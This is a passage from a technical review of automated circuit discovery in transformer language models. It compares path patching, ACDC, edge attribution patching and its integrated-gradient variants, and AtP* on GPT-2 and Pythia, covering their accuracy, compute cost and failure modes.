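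Pruning heads first reduces computation but causes false negatives, since path patching can't find a head that has already been removed. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, *APP* recovered 18 of the 21 heads that automated path patching found in the full model, and its circuit restored 82% of the logit difference, compared with 97% for the full-model circuit. In GPT-2 large, it recovered 92 of 193 heads, and its circuit restored 68%, compared with 93%. The method also ignores MLPs, so it can't be used for tasks such as factual recall.

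#### Following one path at a time

In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of a single complete path. They change the input to the first component, calculate how much its output changes, add only that change to the next component's input, and continue to the logits. In the small network, changing x from 0 to 1 along the path through f₀ and f₁ adds 2 to the input of f₁, which then outputs −2. This matches the copied network's output but doesn't require building the copies.

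Their search starts at the logits and extends a path backwards only while its effect stays above a threshold. This assumes that a longer path never has a larger effect than the part already measured. The assumption fails if two inputs to a component cancel, because the component then appears unimportant and the search stops before measuring each input separately. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. On a shared benchmark, it was among the best methods for GPT-2 small but did poorly on a Qwen2.5 model. Brunello and colleagues suspect that on the Qwen2.5 model it kept revisiting the same edges and found too few new ones.

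Another approach splits nonlinear components into parts so that each path gets its own term. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, write the output of an MLP that receives two inputs as the sum of its output on the first alone, its output on the second alone, and a compensation term that makes up the difference. In the small network with x = 1, f₁ receives 2 from f₀ and 1 from x. It would output −2 on the first alone and 0 on the second alone, but it outputs −4 on their sum, so the compensation term is −2. The split is exact, but the compensation term, which is half of the output here, belongs to neither path.

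They divided each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 such parts and looked for paths that appeared in the circuits for texts with induction but not in those for altered texts without it. Removing the 466 paths they found changed the model's prediction on almost every sample, while removing 500 random paths had far less effect. The induction paths also included paths for attending to the previous token, as the textbook account predicts.

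#### Contributions that add up

Effects measured one path at a time generally don't sum to the total effect. In the small network, changing x from 0 to 1 along each path separately gives +1 for the direct path, +2 through f₀, 0 through f₁ and −2 through both. These sum to +1, but changing x along all four paths at once lowers y by 1.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, define contributions that always add up. They move the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value, multiply the gradients along each path at every step, and average the products. As x moves from 0 to 1, h moves from 0 to 3, and f₁ has a slope of −2 for the last two-thirds of the way. The four contributions are therefore:

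- x to y: 1
- x through f₀ to y: 2
- x through f₁ to y: −2 × ⅔ = −4/3
- x through f₀ and f₁ to y: 2 × (−4/3) = −8/3

The contributions sum to −1, the true change. In a linear network, they equal the results of path patching. In other networks, they measure something slightly different, since they describe the whole transition from the baseline rather than the effect of one replacement.

Liu and colleagues also find the strongest paths without listing them all. Their search calculates an upper limit on the contribution of any complete path that starts with a given partial path, and always extends the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path's contribution exceeds every remaining limit, no path still to be found can contribute more. The search worked on a laptop for a network with about 10²⁸ paths, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths requested.

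They tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina. In one handwritten-digit classifier, a neuron was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3", because strong positive and negative paths from it cancelled out. They have not applied the method to language models, where the gradients could be misleading because gradually changing the input produces points that correspond to no token.

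## Finding edges by search or by gradient

In the indirect object and induction experiments, researchers looked at the result of each patch before choosing the next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes such work as three steps: choose a behaviour and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and patch repeatedly until only the necessary connections remain. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the last step by patching edges one at a time. Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues used a gradient to rank the edges instead, and recovered circuits previously found by hand better overall than ACDC did. This was surprising because their scores only approximate the kind of measurement ACDC makes.

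### Removing one edge at a time

ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the logits. At each component, it tests the incoming edges in turn:

1. Replace the value on the edge with its value from the counterfactual run. All the edges that ACDC has already removed carry their counterfactual values too.
2. Run the model and measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the patched output.
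3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

If G is the full model, H is the graph so far and H′ is H without the edge under test, ACDC removes the edge when

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ.

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. τ limits the rise at each step, not the total, so many small errors can add up.

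On the indirect object task, with τ at 0.0575, ACDC ran for eight minutes on one GPU and returned a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced the circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the hand-traced circuit.

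ACDC partly solves the problem of backup components because its removals accumulate. Suppose two heads output a and b, both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run, and the model computes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). This is an OR, so noising one head at a time would miss both. ACDC removes the first head it tests, then keeps the second, which has become necessary, so the order of testing determines which head is kept. A gradient-based ranking misses both because the gradient is zero around a = b = 1. Conmy and colleagues built this arrangement into a toy transformer and confirmed that ACDC found one input and a gradient-based ranking found neither.

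The choice of metric also affects which edges ACDC finds. To measure how well it recovered hand-found circuits, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and recorded what share of the hand-found edges each circuit contained and what share of the other edges it wrongly included. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for perfect recovery and 0.5 for guessing. On the indirect object task, the area was 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with logit difference. With logit difference, ACDC removes components that work against the right answer, because the circuit scores higher without them, and it never found the negative name movers. With KL divergence it did find them, but only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included several heads missing from the hand-found circuit.

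The replacement value can matter even more. One test used a transformer compiled from a program that reverses lists, so its circuit was known exactly. ACDC recovered that circuit perfectly when it replaced values with zeros, but the area under the ROC curve fell to 0.200 when it used counterfactual values.

#### How the cost grows

ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of edges, as *SafeSeek* (2026) notes, and therefore roughly with the square of the number of components. Syed and colleagues mistakenly write that the number of forward passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Conmy and colleagues mention exponential growth only when describing the number of paths in causal scrubbing. Their only comments on ACDC's speed are that each test is quick and that there are many edges to test.

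Later measurements agree with them. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports that ACDC took between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes on each of ten behaviours in GPT-2 small. That is fewer than one per edge, probably because ACDC doesn't need to test the incoming edges of a component that has lost all its outgoing edges, since that component can no longer affect the output.

### Ranking all edges from one gradient

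Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces this search with a ranking. It scores each edge with the gradient estimate from the small network, averaging the size of the estimate over many prompt pairs. Syed and colleagues then keep the k edges with the highest scores. Unlike in ACDC, removing one edge doesn't change the score of another.

EAP can't use KL divergence from the clean output as its metric. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so its gradient is zero at the clean run. Every edge would therefore score zero, including edges that change the output greatly when patched. For example, suppose the model divides its probability equally between two answers. Moving 0.1 of probability from one to the other gives a divergence of about 0.02, while moving 0.01 gives about 0.0002. The divergence shrinks a hundredfold when the change shrinks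 tenfold, so its slope falls to zero as the change does. ACDC avoids this problem because it measures the divergence after a full replacement. For EAP, Syed and colleagues used a task-specific metric, such as the logit difference.

"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compared EAP with ACDC on the indirect object task, the greater-than task and a docstring task. In the docstring task, a four-layer model without MLPs reads a Python function and the start of its documentation, and must supply the next argument's name. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had traced the circuit for this task by hand. By area under the curve, EAP did best on two of the three tasks and had the highest average, while ACDC with KL divergence did best on the third.

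### How worse estimates gave better circuits

Syed and colleagues plotted the gradient scores against activation patching results on the docstring task. The R² was only 0.27, so the gradient scores explained about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that the gradient overestimates an edge's importance by about a factor of two.

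Random scatter alone would bring the slope down to about a half, so a slope of 0.531 doesn't establish a general twofold error. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so the estimated and measured effects have almost exactly the same spread. The estimates for some edges are much too large, however. As Syed and colleagues moved the value on these edges gradually from clean to counterfactual, the logit difference changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial gradient overestimated the total change. All the examples they show are edges from the embeddings, where a mixture of two tokens is an input the model never normally receives.

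A method can still rank edges well when its scores are inaccurate. If every score were twice the true effect, the top k edges would be the same. The errors on the docstring task were less regular, but only the order near the top affects a small circuit. On the indirect object task, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. EAP also ranks edges by absolute value, so it can keep the negative name movers, which ACDC discards when it uses logit difference. This probably helped EAP on the indirect object task, because the hand-found circuit includes those heads.

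#### Hand-found circuits as the answer key

Much of the puzzle may come from treating hand-found circuits as correct. The reference circuit for the indirect object task has 1,041 edges, but Wang and colleagues did not test each one separately. Conmy and colleagues built this list by joining every head in one class to every head in the classes it connects to, then adding all the edges between these heads and the MLPs. A search that correctly removes an unnecessary edge from the list is therefore scored as having made an error.

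The flaw in the hand-found docstring circuit is more obvious, because the circuit favours the wrong argument name. Its average logit difference is −1.6 when only its 37 edges keep their clean values, whereas the full model favours the right name with an average of 0.48. An ACDC circuit of 98 edges scored 0.32, much closer to the full model.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that no two of seven earlier projects patched in quite the same way. They differed in whether they replaced nodes or edges, which token positions they patched and what values they inserted. Whether an edge counts as necessary can depend on these choices, so an automated method may match a hand-found circuit partly because it makes similar ones.

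Models with known circuits can help separate these explanations. *InterpBench* (2024) trained transformers to implement specified circuits, then tried to recover them. ACDC did significantly better than EAP, the reverse of the earlier result. This suggests that errors in the hand-found circuits had helped EAP in the original comparison. The evidence isn't conclusive, since some of the paper's tests raised doubts about whether the trained models follow the intended circuits exactly.

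### Pruning by gradient before searching

EAP and ACDC can also be used in sequence. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues used EAP to discard low-scoring edges and then ran ACDC on the rest. This recovered the circuit found by hand better than EAP alone. They recommended this order for future work because EAP removes most edges with little compute, and ACDC's exact patching can then correct overestimates among those that remain.

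*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) keeps the first stage but replaces ACDC with edge pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn how much of each edge to keep. Neither version can recover an edge that the gradient-based first stage wrongly discards, so that stage has to keep many more edges than the final circuit needs. Khadka found that keeping 3,000 edges was enough for most behaviours tested in GPT-2 small, but induction needed about 16,000, half of the graph.

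### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) tried to improve the scores themselves rather than correct them afterwards. They adapted integrated gradients, a 2017 method for identifying which parts of an input matter. The method averages the gradient at several points between two inputs, so a near-zero gradient at one point doesn't determine the score.

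In the small network, averaging the gradient along the patch corrects the score of f₀ from +2 to its true effect of 0, because the gradients of 1 and −1 over the two halves cancel. This works for any smooth network with enough steps, because adding up the gradient's contribution at each step gives the total change.

This version follows the patch itself, so each component needs its own set of runs. To reduce the number of runs, implementations move all the components in one layer together, which can change the scores of individual components. If f₀ consisted of two parts that each output x, as in the earlier example, moving both together would score each part at 0, although patching either one alone raises y by 1.

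Hanna and colleagues use a cheaper version. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts, run the whole model on each blend, and read all the gradients from those runs:

score = (change in the sender's output) · (average gradient at the receiver's input over m blends).

They call this EAP-IG and use m = 5, which makes it about five times slower than EAP. *MIB* (2025) calls the two versions EAP-IG-activations, which repeats the averaging for each layer, and EAP-IG-inputs, which does it once for the whole model.

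The all-at-once version gives −2/3 for f₀, not 0. When x itself moves from 0 to 1, f₁ is flat for only the first third of the way, so the gradient of y with respect to f₀ averages −1/3, which is then multiplied by 2.

| | Exact effect | Gradient at clean point | Averaged along the patch | Averaged along the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge from f₀ to y | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Edge from f₀ to f₁ | −2 | 0 | −2 | −8/3 |
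| Edge from x to f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4/3 |
| f₀ as a whole | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2/3 |

The scores in the last column instead divide up the change that occurs when everything changes together, as the path contributions of Liu and colleagues do. The scores of the two edges into f₁ therefore add up to −4, the full change in its output. Patching only the edge from x to f₁ has no effect, but the edge still receives a share because it helps push f₁ past its flat region.

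Blending also makes KL divergence usable, because its gradient is generally not zero at a blended input. *Beyond Patching* notes another advantage, that this version ranks edges by the same quantity researchers often use to judge a finished circuit, its KL divergence from the full model.

#### More faithful circuits without smaller errors

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They built each circuit backwards from the logits, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge leading into a component already in the circuit. They then replaced everything outside the circuit and scaled the circuit's performance so that 0 was the full model's performance on the counterfactual prompts and 1 its performance on the clean prompts.

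EAP-IG matched or beat EAP overall, and the largest differences were on two tasks:

- In subject-verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by a plural verb, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had given a low score to the edge from the embeddings to MLP0, which is essential here. Many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges in the circuit, and at 100 and 200 edges, pruning these heads left nothing.
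- In a task on word categories, where "diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems", EAP's circuit of 2,000 edges was only about halfway to full faithfulness. EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at that size.

On the indirect object task, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used logit difference, while activation patching quickly passed 0.8. So better estimates would have helped. But activation patching also scores each edge separately, so its circuits aren't necessarily the best available.

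EAP-IG's scores had a linear correlation above 0.8 with the measured patching effects on every task, higher than EAP's, and its first 50 or so edges overlapped more with those that activation patching ranked highest. Ranking the top edges correctly matters more than ordering the rest, because a few edges have large effects and thousands have almost none. EAP-IG's success didn't come from more accurate estimates of patching effects, since its average errors were smaller than EAP's by only a tiny fraction. Its ranking of all the edges agreed less with activation patching than EAP's did.

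The simpler method of averaging two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the counterfactual run, did nearly as well as EAP-IG, which beat it only on subject-verb agreement. Much of EAP-IG's benefit therefore seems to come from not relying on the clean run's gradient alone.

### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

In the indirect object task, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task was 51% faithful. A circuit can therefore score well on overlap with the hand-found circuit and still fail to produce the behaviour. A single missing edge can cause this failure, as happens in subject-verb agreement when the edge into MLP0 is missing, but overlap counts that edge the same as any other. In the indirect object task, including MLPs can't raise a circuit's overlap score, because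 the hand-found circuit has none.

The same problem arises when researchers compare circuits for different tasks. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Node overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86 across all pairs, but much of that correlation comes from pairs with very high or very low overlap. The circuit for word categories and the one for naming a capital's country overlapped moderately (0.58). The word-category circuit was 61% faithful on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit was only 20% faithful on the word-category task. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't predict this difference. The word-category circuit is also much larger, which probably helps it work on other tasks.

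A faithful circuit can also be incomplete, as happened on the indirect object task. Hanna and colleagues' word-category circuit was more faithful than any circuit built from activation patching scores, so they suspected that it omitted heads that push the output away from the right answer. Comparing a circuit with a hand-found one can reveal such omissions, but only if the hand-found circuit is complete.

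### Choosing a different route between the runs

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that EAP-IG still takes too many steps where the gradient is close to zero. For one edge in the indirect object task, they found that the gradient was nearly flat over the first and last fifths of the straight line between the clean and counterfactual values. Their method instead chooses each step by gradient descent, moving in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its counterfactual output. It then averages the gradients along this bent route.

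Avoiding flat stretches is a doubtful way to estimate activation patching, because they are part of the response and leaving them out can make the estimate worse. In the small network, a route that avoided the flat half of f₁'s response would give the edge from f₀ to f₁ a score of −4, twice its true effect. EAP-GP also multiplies its average gradient by the straight-line difference even though its route bends, so taking more steps may not bring the score closer to the measured effect.

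The method can still produce more faithful circuits. In GPT-2 small, with 2.5% of the edges, Zhang and colleagues report these results for the indirect object task:

| Method | Faithfulness | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 seconds |

This is the most favourable size for EAP-GP on that task. With 1% of the edges, it scored 41.1%, slightly below EAP-IG's 42.5%. In GPT-2 XL, the three methods were within about two points of each other at a similar size. EAP-GP's advantage was more consistent on word categories, where it led at every size in all three GPT-2 models tested.

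### Learning to prune

All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. Khadka asked whether a model could learn a general procedure for finding circuits. EAP-IG first selects 3,000 edges from GPT-2 small. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning then repeatedly chooses to remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all of one component's outgoing edges, or stop. After each cut, one forward pass measures the faithfulness of the remaining circuit. The reward is higher for smaller circuits, with a penalty for any that fall below a target faithfulness.

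Khadka trained one such policy on twelve behaviours, four versions each of the indirect object, greater-than and docstring tasks, and tested it on seven others. It produced fairly faithful circuits for all seven without further training, and brief extra training on each new behaviour improved most of them. The comparison below shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of about 0.9, on a scale based on KL divergence. The syllogism results for the policy include the extra training.

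| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | 725 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |

By this measure, exact search does much better than it did in the 2023 comparison. ACDC found smaller circuits than the policy on nine of ten behaviours. The exception was naming a country's capital, where none of ACDC's three thresholds gave a faithfulness above 0.72. EAP-IG took far less compute than ACDC. Its circuits were nearly as small on greater-than, but needed many more edges when the behaviour was spread across the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports an even larger gap on a different task. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits kept 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79% to 99%.

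The policy doesn't save computation overall. It uses about 2,500 forward passes for each behaviour, fewer than ACDC, but training it took about 600,000, and the extra training for each new behaviour took roughly 40,000. Khadka presents it as evidence that the procedure can be learned, not as a replacement that needs less computation.

The policy's choices also reveal errors in the gradient ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in its circuits had EAP-IG scores too low for a circuit of the same size built from the ranking alone. Deleting these edges reduced faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours. Many of them were therefore false negatives in the ranking, kept only because the first selection was large enough, at 3,000 edges, to include them.

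## What attribution patching misses in Pythia-12B

The comparisons between gradient rankings and ACDC relied on circuits found by hand, which contain errors. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used activation patching as the ground truth. They measured the effects of individual nodes in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and ranked the nodes by effect size. Then they asked how many forward passes a researcher would need to find and confirm the K largest effects without knowing that ranking.

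What attribution patching misses matters most in large models. Patching every neuron node in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts. Most researchers only want the few nodes with the largest effects. Measuring each of those takes one pass, but it is hard to know which nodes to measure.

### The cost of verified recall

The researcher ranks the nodes by their attribution patching estimates, then verifies them with activation patching, starting with the highest-ranked. Kramár and colleagues add up the compute used in both stages until the researcher has measured all K nodes with the largest true effects.

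Suppose a model has a million nodes and three of them matter. If the estimates rank those three 1st, 3rd and 8th, verifying nodes in order takes eight passes to find them all, including five on false positives. Ranking a node too high adds only one pass, but a node ranked too low can't be found until every node above it has been checked. If the last of the three is ranked 400,000th instead of 8th, finding it takes 400,000 passes, and in practice the researcher would stop long before reaching it.

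### Saturated attention

Many of the false negatives in Pythia-12B were queries and keys. If only one attention score (the dot product of a query and a key) changes, the attention weight p on that position follows an S-shaped curve with slope p(1 − p). The curve is nearly flat, or saturated, when p is close to 0 or 1.

For example, if a position has an attention weight of 0.001 in the clean run and the counterfactual key raises its score by 8, its weight rises to 0.749. The gradient predicts an increase of only 0.001 × 0.999 × 8, or about 0.008, which is more than 90 times too small.

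A smaller change in the score would do little harm. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight α becomes large only once the score rises by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 in this example. Overestimating the effect is also less serious, because verification removes the resulting false positive. For example, if the weight starts at 0.5 and the score rises by 8, the gradient predicts an increase of 2, but the true increase is 0.5, since a weight cannot exceed 1. Nanda predicted this asymmetry when proposing attribution patching.

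#### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues correct the estimate by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them. For a query, the estimate becomes

(new attention weights − clean attention weights) · (gradient of the metric with respect to those weights).

The new weights come from the counterfactual query and the clean keys. In the example, the first factor contains the true change of 0.748 instead of 0.008.

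Keys take more work, because one key affects the weights of every query at its own position and later ones. Its estimate is therefore a sum over those queries. With T tokens, recomputing every weight for every query and every patched key takes a number of steps proportional to T³. A shortcut reduces this to T². When one score changes, the other weights stay in the same proportions to one another, so the new weight on the patched position determines all of them:

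- The patched position's weight goes from p to p′ = σ(log(p/(1 − p)) + change in score), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
- Every other weight is multiplied by (1 − p′)/(1 − p).

Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On a prompt pair about cities and countries, the correction brought the estimated ranks of many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B much closer to their true ranks. However, it corrects only the first step after the patch, and Zhang and Wang later found that most of the error they measured came from subsequent steps.

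An attention score can also have almost no gradient without being saturated. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Removing either of the first two scores shifts all the weight to the other position and leaves the output at 1, which is a form of self-repair within a single head. Removing both lowers the output to 0. Recomputing the softmax doesn't help, because each single patch has zero effect. Activation patching also gives zero, so Kramár and colleagues' test would not count this as a false negative.

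### Effects that nearly cancel

The second kind of false negative occurs when a node affects the output by two routes that almost cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect, through later layers, is −0.90, so the true total is +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

This node does have an effect, unlike f₀ in the small network, whose routes cancelled completely. Activation patching would find it if the researcher tested nodes that far down the list.

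Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero each time. This has the same effect on the estimate as holding the layer's output at its clean value. Routes through the layer drop out, so they can no longer cancel the others. With L layers, the score for a node is

score = (1/(L − 1)) · Σ |estimate with layer ℓ removed|,

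where the sum runs over all L layers. The divisor is L − 1 because removing the node's own layer always gives zero.

Pythia-12B has 36 layers. If the indirect effect in the example passes through only one of them, removing that layer gives 1.00, removing the node's own layer gives 0, and removing any of the other 34 gives 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 0.34)/35, about 0.038. This is still below the true effect of 0.10 but almost four times the original estimate, which could move the node up a long way in the ranking. A node whose whole effect passes through one later layer loses only 1/35 of its score.

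To check the explanation, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons whose ranks GradDrop had corrected most. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for nodes that have a direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its low estimate, the effects that cancelled must have come through two indirect routes.

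They call the method with both corrections AtP*. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes gives these approximate costs for one prompt pair:

| Method | What it adds | Total for Pythia-12B, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | 4 |
| With the query-key fix | Recomputed attention weights | Less than 6 |
| AtP* | One more backward pass for each layer | Less than 78 |

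Reusing intermediate results between the backward passes roughly halves the cost of GradDrop.

### Patching many nodes at once

Kramár and colleagues also tested methods that need no gradients. These methods patch many nodes in one run, on the assumption that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects.

- **Subsampling** patches a random set of nodes in each run, including each node with probability p. A node's estimated effect is the average over the runs that included it minus the average over the runs that didn't.
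- **Blocks** divides the nodes into fixed random groups, patches each group once, and then tests individual nodes from the groups with the largest effects.
- **Hierarchical search** puts the groups inside larger groups and works down from the top.

The city prompt has seven tokens, which gives Pythia-12B about 5.2 million neuron nodes. With blocks of 250 nodes, the first stage takes about 20,600 runs. If a single neuron caused the whole effect, a hierarchical search that splits each group into three could find it in about 42 runs. But real effects are spread over many nodes, and a group can look unimportant when positive and negative effects within it cancel.

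### Results on single pairs and on many

The main comparisons used three single prompt pairs and two larger sets:

| Prompts | Clean | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| City | "City: Barcelona", then "Country:" | Beijing in place of Barcelona |
| Indirect object | Michael and Jessica go to a bar, and Michael gives a drink to | Ashley gives the drink |
| Random | A passage from the Pile, a large text collection | An unrelated passage from the Pile |
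| Indirect object, 120 pairs | Two names chosen from six, one of them repeated | Three different names |
| Article, 100 pairs | The next word should be "a", as before "boat" | The next word should be "an", as before "apple" |

The metric was the negative log probability of the clean answer. For each prompt set, Kramár and colleagues examined MLP neurons, attention nodes or both, treating the two kinds separately. The attention nodes were each head's query, key, value and output, and every node was counted separately at each token position. The researchers used each neuron's value after its nonlinear function, which makes no difference to activation patching but removes one source of error from the gradient approximation in attribution patching.

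Attribution patching found the nodes with the largest effects using less compute than any method that patches groups, and AtP* did better still. Few false negatives remained. When Kramár and colleagues required only 90% of the top nodes to be found, the compute needed fell sharply, so much of the compute for finding all of them was due to a small minority of badly ranked nodes.

Attribution patching and AtP* were only somewhat less effective on the random pair. This is tentative evidence, from a single pair, that neither method depends on closely matched prompts or a compact circuit.

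On the larger sets, attribution patching still did well, especially with the query-key fix, but GradDrop helped less. Near-cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt pair. Because attribution patching takes the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, one pair with an estimate close to zero barely lowers the average over a hundred pairs.

#### When GradDrop is worth its cost

Kramár and colleagues also summarized each method's results as a single number, its relative cost. They divided the number of passes the method needed to find the top K nodes by K, the number needed by an oracle that verifies nodes in order of true effect. They then averaged this ratio over all values of K, weighting each by 1/K, so finding the ten nodes with the largest effects counts about as much as finding the next ninety.

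By this measure, AtP* can look worse than attribution patching with only the query-key fix. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop can take the equivalent of about 70 forward passes before verification begins, while the oracle would find the top ten nodes in ten. That is a lot of extra computation for a researcher who wants only those ten nodes and has no bad false negatives among them, but little for one who would otherwise search through thousands.

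Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for single prompt pairs. For many pairs, they recommend the query-key fix for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons. Their evidence covers only the Pythia models and the ranking of nodes. They did not test whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate. They also averaged true effects over each set of prompts, so a node that responds to only one name ranks low even if it matters whenever that name appears, and they saw a few such nodes.

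The direction of patching also matters. All these results come from noising, and when the researchers switched to denoising on the 120 indirect object pairs, AtP* did noticeably worse. They had no satisfactory explanation for this.

### Larger nodes and single edges

Kramár and colleagues chose small nodes because they are the most numerous and because a small replacement is more likely to have a linear effect. For whole layers, they suggest ordinary activation patching. Later measurements in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) support that advice. On 100 pairs of indirect object prompts, the correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.006 for the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large. The paper's own method, which replaces the gradient with a different backward calculation, reached 0.956. A researcher couldn't rely on attribution patching's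 scores here, although some of the estimates may still have been useful, since a few extreme values can ruin a correlation.

Holding layer normalisation's rescaling factor constant, as Nanda suggested, also works better for large patches than for small ones. Kramár and colleagues calculated that, in a simplified model that only rescales its input, this almost always reduces the error when the clean and counterfactual vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, but often increases it when they are closer together. Replacing one neuron or head barely changes the direction of the residual stream, so the ordinary gradient usually works better for these small patches.

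The idea behind the query-key fix also applies to edges. For an edge into a neuron, the researcher can calculate the neuron's new input, recompute its output exactly, and only then apply the gradient. In the small network, the edge from f₀ to f₁ had an estimate of 0 and a true effect of −2. With this correction, f₁ receives 2 and outputs −2, and the gradient of y with respect to f₁ is 1, so the estimate is −2.

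For edges into queries and keys, the correction multiplies the compute needed for scoring by 8 on a 15-token prompt, and by about 140 on a 1,024-token prompt in Pythia-12B, according to Kramár and colleagues' formula. They leave GradDrop out of the edge version because scoring the edges separately already shows most routes that would cancel within a node.

### Bounding the largest effect missed

A researcher who has verified the top 1,024 nodes still doesn't know whether a large effect remains among the rest. Kramár and colleagues use subsampling to put an upper limit on it:

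1. Patch random subsets of the remaining nodes, over many runs.
2. For each node, calculate D, the average effect of the runs that included it minus the average of the runs that didn't.
3. Choose a threshold θ and test the hypothesis that the node's true effect is at least θ, using t = (θ − |D|)/(standard error of D). A large t makes the hypothesis implausible.
4. Find the smallest θ for which the test rejects this hypothesis for every remaining node.

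For instance, if D is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, a threshold of 0.05 gives t = 3. If the estimate comes from many runs, a true effect of 0.05 would produce a result this low only about 0.13% of the time. The researcher can rule out an effect that large with 99% confidence, but not quite with 99.9%.

Testing millions of nodes doesn't weaken the guarantee, even though that many tests usually produce some false alarms by chance. The bound requires the test to reject, for every node, the hypothesis that the node's effect is θ or more. If one node does have an effect that large, the bound is wrong only if the test wrongly rejects the hypothesis for that node.

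On a single prompt pair, the method found the largest missed effect fairly early. On a larger set with no large effect left to find, the bound kept tightening as the number of runs increased. The method also saves the most compute on larger sets, because each run can use a different prompt pair, while verifying 1,024 nodes on all 120 indirect object pairs takes 122,880 runs.

#### The assumption that effects add

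The bound depends on effects being roughly additive. If nodes interact in pairs, the expected value of D is

D = effect of the node + p × (sum of its interactions with all the other nodes).

Kramár and colleagues used p = 0.01 or 0.03 because they found that higher values consistently did worse. A small p limits the bias from each interaction, but there may be many interactions. The indirect object prompt has 15 tokens, which gives Pythia-12B about 86,000 attention nodes, so a run with p = 0.01 patches several hundred at once. If a node's interactions with the others mostly have the same sign, the bias could be large. Kramár and colleagues found that the measured effects were usually close to normally distributed, as additivity predicts for a single prompt pair. They suggest a bootstrap test when the effects are not.

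Additivity can fail badly when the patched set includes most of a circuit, as it did for the indirect object heads in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising every head did less damage than noising the circuit alone on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual sentences don't explain the failure. Patching a random 1% of nodes, after setting aside the strongest, should cause much less interaction.

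Even an accurate bound covers only the effects of single nodes. Two nodes that compensate for each other can both remain undiscovered when the bound correctly rules out a large missed single-node effect.

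## Correcting gradient estimates with curvature or exact measurements

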